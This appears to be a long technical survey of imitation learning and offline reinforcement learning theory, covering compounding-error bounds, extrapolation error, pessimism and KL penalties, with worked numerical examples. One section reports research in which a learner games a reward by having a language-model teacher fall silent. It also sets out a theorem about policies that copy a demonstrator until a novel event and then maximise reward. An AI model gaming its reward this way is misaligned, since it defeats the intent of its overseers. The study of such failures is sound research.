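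Suppose the learner has a list of $M$ deterministic policies that includes the expert's, and picks one that agrees with all $N$ recorded runs. A policy that disagrees with the expert in at least a fraction $q$ of runs passes this check with probability at most $(1-q)^N \le e^{-qN}$. The probability that at least one such policy on the list passes is therefore at most $Me^{-qN}$. With a million policies and 1,000 runs, the chosen policy disagrees with the expert in fewer than 1.9 per cent of runs, with 99 per cent confidence. This bound does not depend on the horizon, so it is the same for runs of ten steps and runs of ten thousand.

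*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, develops this idea for policies that assign probabilities to actions. The policy is trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the expert's actions. Over a run, this sum is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of choices. Minimising it therefore fits the policy to whole runs, and the guaranteed limit on the reward lost relative to the expert, as a share of the largest possible total reward, does not grow with the horizon.

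This is consistent with the $H^2$ of Rajaraman and colleagues. In the calculation above, the loss is at most about $H\ln(M)/N$. If the same rule applies at every step, $M$ need not depend on the horizon. In their setting, each step may need its own rule, so with $|A|$ possible actions there are $M = |A|^{|S|H}$ policies. Then $\ln M = H|S|\ln|A|$, which brings back the second factor of $H$. A driver who handles a bend the same way whenever it appears is much easier to learn from than one whose correct response depends on the step number.

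### Continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that imitation errors can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions vary continuously, as they do for a robot arm or a steering wheel. This can happen even though the systems in their main theorem are stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially quickly, both without control and under the expert's control. The expert is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state.

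The theorem covers learned policies that the paper calls simple. A simple policy looks only at the current state, its average action changes smoothly with that state, and any random noise in its actions is the same everywhere. For a certain family of systems, some learner can achieve an average error of order $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's states from $n$ demonstrations. Yet for any algorithm that returns simple policies, there is a system in the family where the expected extra cost in operation is at least

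$$C\,\min\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy can vary. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The result holds for this kind of policy however the learner found it, so it covers behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning, provided the learner does not interact further with the system.

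#### Two systems with the same recordings

The proof uses two systems that produce the same expert recordings but need opposite corrections, much like the two worlds of the lane. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the controller adds a command $u$ to $x$ and a command $v$ to $y$. With the paper's parameter $\mu$ set to 1/4, the next states are as follows.

| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ |
|---|---|---|
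| System 1 | $1.25x + 0.375y + u$ | $-0.375x + 0.5y + v$ |
| System 2 | $-0.9375x + 0.375y + u$ | $0.5y + v$ |

Without commands, both systems settle to zero. The recordings start with $x = 0$, where the expert in each system sets $u = -0.375y$ and $v = 0$. This keeps $x$ at zero while $y$ halves at each step. The recordings are identical and contain no information about how either system behaves when $x$ is not zero.

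A learner that copies the expert on these states will use a command close to $u = -0.375y + ax$ for some number $a$ that the data do not determine. If a small error moves $x$ away from zero, each step multiplies $x$ by $1.25 + a$ in system 1 and by $-0.9375 + a$ in system 2. The error shrinks in system 1 only if $a$ is between $-2.25$ and $-0.25$, and in system 2 only if $a$ is between $-0.0625$ and $1.9375$. These ranges do not overlap, so for any $a$ the error grows by at least 9 per cent per step in at least one system.

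Without commands, system 1 is stable only because $y$ pushes back against $x$, and copying the expert cancels that push. A learner that sent no commands would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. If the learner knew which system it was in, it could choose a suitable $a$. Simchowitz and colleagues note that with known dynamics, one could avoid the problem by searching only among policies that keep the system stable.

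The full proof also needs a source of initial error, because a learner could copy a purely linear expert exactly from enough noiseless demonstrations. Half of the runs therefore start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. The expert moves from there to the origin in one step, but the learner lands slightly off the origin in the $x$ direction, where it has no data.

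#### The simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version of system 1 with a slightly smaller $\mu$. They trained neural networks on 8,192 expert runs and tested each method from 80 starting states for up to 32 steps. The expert keeps $x$ at zero, so they measured how far $x$ drifted from zero under each policy.

As the cloned policy trained, its error on held-out expert data fell, but its drift in operation rose. A developer who chose the version with the lowest held-out error would have chosen one of those that drifted most. Over the longer runs, purely random commands caused less drift than any learned policy, because the system is stable and damps random disturbances. However, the system was designed to be difficult, so the simulation confirms the mechanism but does not show how often it affects real robots.

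#### Ways around the result

More complicated policies did better in the simulation. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, drifted less than plain cloning. Action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between, reduced the drift further. With chunks of four or eight actions, the drift did not grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues think chunking works because the system is stable. The commands within a chunk do not react to the error, so they cannot amplify it, and the error shrinks on its own.

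A one-dimensional example shows the benefit of randomness more simply. Suppose that the next state is either $1.1x + u$ or $-1.1x + u$, and the learner does not know which. Any smooth, deterministic rule lets small errors grow in at least one of the two cases. A policy can instead toss a coin at each step to choose between $u = 1.1x$ and $u = -1.1x$. One choice cancels the error completely, and the other makes it 2.2 times as large. Starting from an error of 0.001, the chance that any error remains after eight steps is 1 in 256. If the loss from an error cannot exceed 1, the expected loss at any step is never more than about 0.002. The definition of a simple policy rules this policy out because its amount of randomness depends on the state. A policy with memory could instead use one observed step to determine the sign, then cancel the error from then on.

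Simchowitz and colleagues prove that these tricks have limits. When the system is unstable without control, the error can grow like $2^H$ for every algorithm that learns only from expert recordings, even if its policy is random, abrupt or able to remember the past. At that rate, an error of one in a million would become large in about 20 steps. The theorem requires the number of state dimensions to grow with the logarithm of the horizon, so it does not contradict the one-dimensional example, even though that system is also unstable.

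More varied expert data can prevent the problem. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region and the expert's control stabilizes the system, the error of plain cloning with smooth policies grows only in proportion to $H$, even if the system is unstable without control. In the two-system example, recordings with a little variation in $x$ would show how the expert corrects it, and so what $a$ should be. Random noise in the expert's commands can produce this variation. The theorem's assumption that the states are spread out removes much of the gap in support, because the recordings then include states on every side of the expert's usual path.

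### Why the results are compatible

A quadratic upper bound and an exponential lower bound can both hold because they refer to different kinds of training error. Ross and Bagnell count an action as a mistake if it differs from the expert's at all, even if the learner steers at 3.01 degrees and the expert at 3. A learner with continuous actions will make such a mistake on almost every step, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the quadratic bound is true but useless. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple case in which a learner sees $n$ exact values of an unknown function with limited slope. It can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$, but its probability of being exactly right is zero at every sample size.

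Rounding the expert's steering angles to whole degrees lets a policy match the rounded angles exactly, but the rounding is itself a small error and can grow exponentially like any other.

In both settings, the extra cost depends on how much an action affects the rest of the run. With costs of at most 1 per step, a wrong action can add at most $H$ to the total, so the total extra cost is limited if mistakes are rare. With continuous actions, every step has a small error, so it matters how quickly the future cost changes with the action. If changing the action by one unit never changes the future cost by more than $K$, the extra cost is at most $K$ times the summed training error. $K$ does not depend on the horizon if the learned policy keeps the system stable, but it can be exponentially large if the policy makes the system unstable, and expert data do not show which kind of policy the learner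 has.

| Result | Actions | Measure of training error | Main assumption | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Discrete | Rate of wrong actions per step | Deterministic expert | At most $\varepsilon H^2$ |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Discrete | Rate of wrong actions per step | Finite states, rules may change at each step | Order $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ in the worst case |
| Foster, Block and Misra | Discrete in typical uses | Mismatch over whole runs | Expert is in the policy class | Share of reward lost does not grow with $H$ |
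| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable systems | Continuous | Distance between actions | Simple policies, unknown dynamics | Exponential in $H$ in the worst case |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable systems | Continuous | Distance between actions | Any policy, unknown dynamics | Exponential in $H$ in the worst case |

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The favourable results assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot do so. For example, a self-driving car may fail to recognise the hand gestures that human drivers respond to at a junction, and a humanoid robot's body differs from a human's. The paper separates this misspecification error from optimisation error, which comes from an imperfect search for the best policy, and finite-sample error,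 which comes from having few demonstrations. More data or computing power can reduce the last two errors but cannot give a policy abilities it lacks.

Such a learner has to make some mistakes, so it matters which ones it makes. By slipping in Centre, it loses one step in world 1 and all the remaining steps in world 2, with the same training error in both. It cannot tell from the recordings where a slip would do little harm. For this reason, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that interaction with the environment is essential in the misspecified case.

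They also prove a bound for a learner that knows the visitation distribution of every policy available to it. Their algorithm chooses the policy whose visits best match the expert's. Let $\Delta$ be the total difference between the expert's visitation distribution and that of the closest available policy. The learner's loss is then at most $3\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ corresponds to the horizon. More data cannot remove the $\Delta$ term, but that term grows only in proportion to the horizon. In the lane with $H = 100$, the visits of a policy with a 1 per cent slip rate differ from the expert's by 0.04 in world 1 and by 0.74 in world 2. Comparing visits therefore reveals a danger that the training error does not show, but computing the visits requires the transition table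 or test drives.

Copying the expert can be the wrong aim. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a humanoid that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get there, so practice from the expert's mid-air states would be wasted. They recommend also practising from states that good policies within the learner's abilities would reach.

### Language models

Developers often train a language model on written demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, show that this is behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is that text plus the new token. During training, the model predicts each token after a passage the demonstrator wrote. When the model is used, it continues from text it wrote itself, which may differ from anything in the demonstrations.

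An example that Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen shows what can happen when a predictor runs on its own output. The predictor has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ when its input is the previous correct output. When its input is its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes in a sequence of length $T$ can be

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12.$$

The formula describes a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which each error reverses all later outputs until another error reverses them back. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a length of 100, an average of 28.7 outputs are wrong, compared with one when the previous output is always correct. As the sequence gets longer, the share of wrong outputs approaches half.

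Errors in ordinary text are easier to recover from than errors in this chain, since a writer can correct a false statement in the next sentence. The theory is also more favourable for tokens than for steering angles. Simchowitz and colleagues classify token prediction as a discrete problem, in which compounding is at most polynomial in the horizon and training with the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning already uses, can sometimes eliminate it. The bound of Rajaraman and colleagues is of little use here because it depends on the number of states, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ passages of only ten tokens. The bound for whole runs depends on the range of policies instead, but it requires that the model can represent the demonstrator, which may not be true when a person writes with knowledge that is absent from the text.

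These results bound how fast errors can accumulate, but they do not show how fast errors accumulate in current models. Sun and van der Schaar call the shift from the demonstrator's text to the model's own a fundamental challenge for fine-tuning, but they do not measure how it grows over long outputs. They also point out that language models have an advantage over robots, because the rule for adding a token to a text is known exactly, so a developer can let the model write during training and see which states it reaches. This helps less when the next part of the text comes from a user or another program, because the developer cannot compute their replies from the model's output.

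## Offline reinforcement learning and the value of untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning looks for actions that lead to more reward than the expert's. To compare actions, the learner needs a value for each one, including those that never appear in the recordings.

### The Bellman update

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, which keeps the total finite when a task has no fixed end. For every recorded step, with state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the learner moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

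$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

This is the *Bellman update*. The reward and the next state come from the recording, but the maximum covers every action available in $s'$, including those the expert never took there. For an untried action, the estimate is whatever the network happens to output.

In the lane example, the only recorded step is Centre, A, reward 1, Centre. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the update moves the value of A in Centre towards

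$$1+0.99\,\max\{Q(\text{Centre},\text{A}),\,Q(\text{Centre},\text{B})\}.$$

If A has the higher estimate, its value settles where $x = 1 + 0.99x$, which gives the correct answer of 100. If the network instead outputs 110 for B, the value of A settles at $1 + 0.99 \times 110 = 109.9$, so B looks better by 0.1 and the learned policy plays B. Any guess $g$ above 100 for B makes the policy choose it, because $1 + 0.99g$ is less than $g$ exactly when $g$ is greater than 100.

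The policy does much worse than its estimate. If it always plays B in Centre and happens to choose the right action at Edge, it earns a reward every other step, for a total of about 50.3. If it chooses the wrong action at Edge, it earns 1. A designer who knew that no step can earn more than 1 could reject the figure of 110, but such limits are usually too loose to help. If the expert earned 0.6 per step, its value would be 60, and a guess of 70 for an untried action would cause the same error without looking impossible.

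Nothing in the data corrects the guess, because only a recorded step with B in Centre would update it directly, and there is none. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this problem *extrapolation error*. They prove that learning from a fixed dataset, with values stored in a table, exactly solves a different task. In that task, every state-action pair missing from the data ends the run and gives a reward equal to the learner's initial value for that pair. In the lane, B would give a reward of 110 and end the run, so the best policy for the altered task is to play B immediately.

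A network can make the error grow, because training on A also changes its output for B. If the output for B always stays 0.1 above the output for A, the value of A settles where $x = 1 + 0.99(x + 0.1)$, which is again 109.9, so a gap of 0.1 inflates both values by about 10. If B stays 2 per cent above A, each update multiplies the values by about $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$, and they grow without limit.

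The learner can overvalue an untried action even if its guesses are not too high on average. Suppose there are nine untried actions, and each independently has an even chance of a guess above the value of the expert's action. The chance that at least one guess exceeds that value is $1 - 2^{-9}$, or 99.8 per cent, and the maximum selects the highest guess. A learner that could act would try the overvalued action, receive less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation can even help such a learner, because it encourages exploration.

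Continuous actions add to the difficulty because an estimated value that rises towards the edge of the recorded actions can keep rising beyond them. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains this using the finding that ReLU networks continue in straight lines beyond their data. In the paper's tests, layer normalisation alone did not reliably prevent the problem.

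### The first experiments with expert data

Fujimoto and colleagues studied this problem on simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper. They trained 15 agents with DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time that pairs a value network with a policy network, and kept the five best as experts. They recorded a million steps from each expert, then trained a new DDPG agent on those steps alone. The new agent soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. On the same recordings, behaviour cloning outperformed every other method in the comparison.

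In another test, two DDPG agents trained together on the same growing dataset, but only one of them chose the actions that went into it. The other agent performed worse in every trial. When the first agent overestimated an action's value, it could try the action and correct the estimate from the result. The second agent's overestimates might never be corrected, because it could not add the actions it overvalued to the dataset.

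Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts the maximum in the Bellman update to actions like those in the data. In the lane, this leaves A as the only action in Centre, and its value settles at exactly 100. They prove that if the environment has no randomness and the dataset consists of whole trajectories, the table-based version finds the best policy that uses only state-action pairs in the data, and that this policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data.

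For larger problems, BCQ trains a second network to propose actions like the recorded ones, adjusts each proposal slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With a single proposal and no adjustment, this is close to behaviour cloning. On the expert data, larger adjustments made the value estimates less stable and the policy worse. BCQ performed about as well as the expert in this test, but behaviour cloning scored higher.

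Fujimoto and colleagues also tried a more general safeguard. They trained four or ten value networks and a policy that favored actions to which the networks gave similar values. The value estimates became stable, but networks can give an action similar values even when no data support them, and the policy still strayed from the expert's actions.

These were small simulations, and the algorithms had no protection against the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar weakness in Atari games, where most algorithms of the time did worse than the single policy that had produced their data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same explanation, that taking the maximum over estimated values can select an untried action whose value is overestimated, and later updates spread the error. The standard remedies it gives include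 pessimism about actions with little support in the data and "in-sample" methods, which learn values only from actions in the dataset.

### Measuring coverage

Whether a dataset can support a policy depends on how often it contains the states and actions that the policy would visit. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this with a *coverage coefficient*. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the data with state $s$ and action $a$, the coefficient of policy $\pi$ is

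$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where the maximum covers the pairs that $\pi$ visits. If a policy would spend half its steps on a pair that makes up a tenth of the data, its coefficient is at least 5. A finite coefficient means that the data satisfy the weaker form of positivity for that policy. The size of the coefficient shows how thin the data are at the worst point.

In the lane example, the expert's own policy has a coefficient of 1, and any policy that ever plays B in Centre has an infinite coefficient. If the data instead contained all six state-action pairs equally often, no policy could have a coefficient above 6.

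Rashidinejad and colleagues write $C^*$ for the coefficient of the best policy. It equals 1 when the best policy produced the data and rises as other behaviour takes up more of the dataset. If the expert is good but not optimal, $C^*$ can be infinite, because the best policy may use an action the expert never tried.

Covering every relevant state-action pair is demanding, but *A Tutorial* (2025), a guide to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, explains that choosing a good model does not generally remove the need for it. Data that vary in all the features a model uses are typically enough for ordinary supervised learning, but not for learning a good policy offline, even under strong assumptions about the model.

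### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner ranks actions by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. Consider a single decision with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, and the data contain 999 records of it. The second gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and its only record happens to show a reward of 1. A learner that compares average recorded rewards picks the second action, although its true average is 0.25.

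Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty from each average to obtain a *lower confidence bound*, a figure that the true average is unlikely to fall below. With $N(a)$ records of action $a$, $|A|$ actions and an allowed error probability of $\delta$, the penalty is

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the first action's penalty is 0.05 and the second's is 1.73. Their lower bounds are 0.45 and −0.73, so the learner picks the first. For an action with no records, the algorithm sets the average to 0 and the penalty to 1, the full range of the reward.

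More data do not remove the need for a penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which choosing the action with the highest average reward loses almost 0.3 in expected reward, even though the best action makes up more than 90 per cent of the data. This happens because the other actions are still so rare that one of them can have a high average by luck.

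#### What pessimism does with expert-only data

In the lane, rewards are never negative, so a pessimistic learner can value the untried action B at 0. If it subtracts a penalty of $b$ from the reward for A at each step, the value of A settles at $100(1-b)$, which is above 0 once there are enough records to bring $b$ below 1. The learner then plays A in Centre, and the error from the guess of 110 disappears.

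The same reasoning applies to any expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Each visited state has one recorded action, and pessimism assigns every other action the lowest possible value, so with enough data it selects the expert's action. It would do so even if B earned 2 per step and were the better choice. At Edge, both actions have the lowest value, so the pessimistic policy has no better basis for choosing between them than the cloned policy.

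Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning can improve on behavioral cloning when the expert's actions vary. If a driver sometimes brakes early and sometimes late at the same bend, a learner with recorded rewards can choose whichever works better, while a cloned policy reproduces the mixture.

#### From expert data to broad data

Rashidinejad and colleagues work out how fast pessimism approaches the best policy across this range. For single decisions with $S \geq 2$ states and $N$ records, the expected loss is of order

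$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With 100 states and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.01 when $C^* = 1$ and 0.11 when $C^* = 2$. Halving the loss takes about twice as many records at the expert end of the range and about four times as many at the broad end. The second term comes from states in which the data never show the best action. For tasks with many steps, the paper proves similar rates at both ends of the range but leaves a gap between its upper and lower bounds in the middle.

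Expert data look better than broad data in this formula because the formula assumes that the expert is optimal. If the expert is optimal, the learner can rely on the expert's choices and hardly needs the rewards. With only one state, choosing the most common action is even better than pessimism when that action is the best one and makes up more than half the records. The rule fails completely if the most common action is a poor one, and the learner may not be able to tell from the records alone whether the expert was optimal.

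### Overlap with the best policy

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about causal inference in *Policy learning "without" overlap*. They study single decisions, such as which treatment to give each patient, and assume that the researcher knows the propensities, which are the probabilities that each patient in the data would receive each treatment. Earlier methods estimated the value of every policy and chose the one with the highest estimate. The guarantees for those methods required every action to have a reasonable propensity for every kind of patient, since a badly estimated policy could get the highest estimate by chance.

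The pessimistic method subtracts a margin of error $R(\pi)$ from each estimate $\hat V(\pi)$ and chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest result. Suppose every estimate is within its margin of the true value $V(\pi)$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under consideration, then

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-2R(\pi^*).$$

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic value. The loss is at most twice the margin for the best policy, however poorly the data cover the other policies.

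If the actions of the best policy have a propensity of at least $c$, the loss is of order $1/\sqrt{cT}$ for $T$ patients, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the set of policies. The older guarantee uses the smallest propensity of any action instead of $c$. If the best treatment has a propensity of one half and a bad one has a propensity of one in a thousand, the new bound is about 22 times smaller.

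This result weakens the positivity assumption but does not remove it. Jin and colleagues assign a value of minus infinity to any policy that calls for an action with zero propensity for a recorded patient. If the data come from a doctor who always treats the same kind of patient the same way, only policies that agree with the doctor on every recorded patient avoid this value. The method can still compete with the best well-covered policy, but it cannot show how much better an untried treatment might have been.

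### When offline learning beats cloning

If pessimism mostly returns the expert's actions, it may seem to have little advantage over cloning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two in theory and experiments. They assume the total reward of a run is at most 1, as when a robot either completes a task or fails.

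When $C^* = 1$, they adapt the worst-case limit of Rajaraman and colleagues to such tasks. The limit drops by a factor of $H$ to $|S|H/N$, which cloning already achieves.

The comparison can change when $C^*$ is slightly above 1, which happens if the expert occasionally errs or if the policy will start from different places than the expert did. It can also change when few states are *critical*, meaning that only a few actions there are good enough. A robot crossing an open room can take many routes, but it has to steer precisely through a narrow doorway. A learner can use recorded rewards to identify which actions are good enough in the open room, while a clone tries to copy the expert everywhere. However, the proof for critical states assumes a minimum number of records for every state-action pair, which data from a deterministic expert alone cannot provide.

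#### Results on the same expert data

The experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. The table gives success rates or normalised scores in per cent, averaged over three training runs. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze. The grasping tasks use a robot arm, and the hammer and door tasks use a simulated hand.

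| Task, with expert data | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| AntMaze, medium, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| AntMaze, large | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |

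Untuned CQL beat cloning in only one of the paper's eleven comparisons. Tuned CQL had the higher average in eight, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without test runs, by checking the learned values for signs of overfitting or underfitting and adjusting the network accordingly. They also gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best result from any point in training.

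The gains on the grasping tasks are larger than the theory for $C^* = 1$ suggests. One possible reason is that the scripted experts were not perfectly consistent or optimal. Another is that the theory treats each state separately, whereas a network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

#### Noisy data against expert data

Changing the data mattered much more than changing the algorithm. For the three grasping tasks, Kumar and colleagues also trained CQL on equally large datasets from a noisy version of the scripted expert, including failed attempts.

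| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

The lane example shows why noise can help. Suppose a driver sometimes takes B in Centre by mistake and then tries either action at Edge. Two such slips are enough to record both actions there. In world 1, the learner calculates that A at Edge is worth $0.99 \times 100 = 99$ because it leads back to Centre, while B leads to the ditch and is worth 0. B in Centre is worth 99.01, less than the 100 for A. The learned policy therefore stays in Centre and returns if something pushes it out. A clone of the same driver would copy both the slips and the wrong turns at Edge.

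Kumar and colleagues prove that noisy data can reduce the growth of the loss from order $H$ to order $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the length of the task, so that a task four times as long has twice the loss instead of four times. The result requires the data to include every state-action pair that the best policy visits with more than a small probability, so noise that never reaches the useful states would not help.

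The learner also needs a way to tell good actions from bad ones. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, found that plain cloning got much worse as they added poor demonstrations. They then used estimated values to choose which recorded actions to copy, and this method learned strong policies from datasets with almost 65 poor actions for every expert one. The hardest of these datasets still contained 100,000 expert steps.

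### Narrow datasets in recent work

In *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity*, Wang and Villalobos-Arias (2026) observe that practical datasets often contain little exploration, which impairs value estimates. Many datasets also mix data from policies of very different skill, and constraining the learner to stay close to that mixture can be too cautious. Wang and Villalobos-Arias therefore adjust the strength of the constraint to the dataset.

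*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in a small experiment how staying close to recorded behaviour can keep a learner from the best action. An action is a point on a plane, and the best one is (0, 0). The 10,000 recorded actions are scattered around (2, 2) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so about 27 of them should lie within 0.5 of the best action. The learner maximises estimated value minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. It settles between the two points, even though its value estimates are higher in the better region. The data contain some evidence for the best action, but the penalty depends on how common an action is.

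For robots, *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) suggests that offline reinforcement learning is better suited to large datasets of mixed quality than to curated successful demonstrations, which are easier to collect. It also warns that CQL's penalty can make value estimates too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends behavior cloning as a baseline because, if a more sophisticated algorithm cannot beat it, the dataset may not contain enough information for improvement, or the algorithm may be overfitting its value estimates.

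### Penalties for departing from an imitator

Developers of language models often train a model to imitate human text, then train it further with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a policy $\pi$ and an imitator $\beta$, it is the average of $\ln(\pi(a)/\beta(a))$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes, measured in nats. If $\pi$ always chooses one action, and $\beta$ gives that action probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$ nats.

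*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty is weakest in unfamiliar situations. A careful imitator with no data on how the demonstrator acts in some situation cannot rule out many actions, so it gives them substantial probability. The reinforcement learner can then choose those actions with little penalty, even if the demonstrator would never take them.

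In the lane, suppose an imitator has seen A chosen 1,000 times in Centre and B never. A standard rule for estimating probabilities adds one imaginary observation of each action, which gives B a probability of 1 in 1,002. The penalty for playing B in Centre is then 6.9 nats. At Edge, where the imitator has no observations, each action has a probability of one half and a penalty of only 0.7 nats. The penalty therefore does little to prevent the action that leads to the ditch.

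A learner can have a small penalty when measured against the imitator but a large one when measured against the demonstrator. If the demonstrator never takes an action and the imitator takes it with probability 0.001, a learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero penalty, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that gives weight to every computer program that could explain the demonstrator, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program that fits the data, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximises reward. The recordings fit both programs equally well, just as they fit both worlds of the lane. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A learner can follow it after the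 event for a total penalty of about 14 nats. More training data do not reduce this penalty for a given event that has still not happened.

The paper also reports an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was both the student and the imitator. When the teacher could diverge from the imitator by at most 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because the imitator was likely to predict silence once the pattern was established. Another language model compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model's over the trained teacher's 88.7 per cent of the time.

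With a limit of 10 nats, silence was less complete but still common. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would be so silent in even that share of real conversations. The experiment supports their claim that a learner can exploit the excess probability an imitator gives to simple behaviour. It does not test the full theorem, which concerns an imitator too demanding to compute, and they say that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

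Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the expert gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. At Edge, some plausible models never play A and others never play B, so both actions get zero probability and the imitator has to ask. If the plausible models include the true one, a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the expert. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator, and the method needs someone available to answer when it asks for help.

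## Rewards inferred from expert behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning needs recorded rewards, which many demonstrations lack. A dashboard camera records what a driver does, but not how much the driver cares about arriving early or keeping away from the kerb. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer these values from the driver's choices. Unlike a cloned policy, a reward function can guide a learner in states where the driver left no example to copy. But it has to be right in those states, and the recordings contain little evidence about them.

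### The feasible reward set

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define it by total reward. Let $p$ be the environment's transition model, $\pi^E$ the expert's policy and $V_{r,p}(\pi)$ the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Then

$$\mathcal{R}_p=\{\,r : V_{r,p}(\pi^E)=\max_{\pi}V_{r,p}(\pi)\,\}.$$

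An earlier definition required the expert's action to be best in every state. Nobody can check this from the expert's recordings, because they don't include the states the expert never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that no other policy earns more from the expert's starting point.

The set always contains many rewards. A reward of zero everywhere belongs to it whatever the expert does, because every policy is then optimal. Complete knowledge of the transitions does not narrow the set to a single reward either. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves this for experts who take every action with some probability and better actions more often. Let $\Phi$ assign any number to each state. With discount factor $\gamma$, the reward

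$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,E[\Phi(s')]$$

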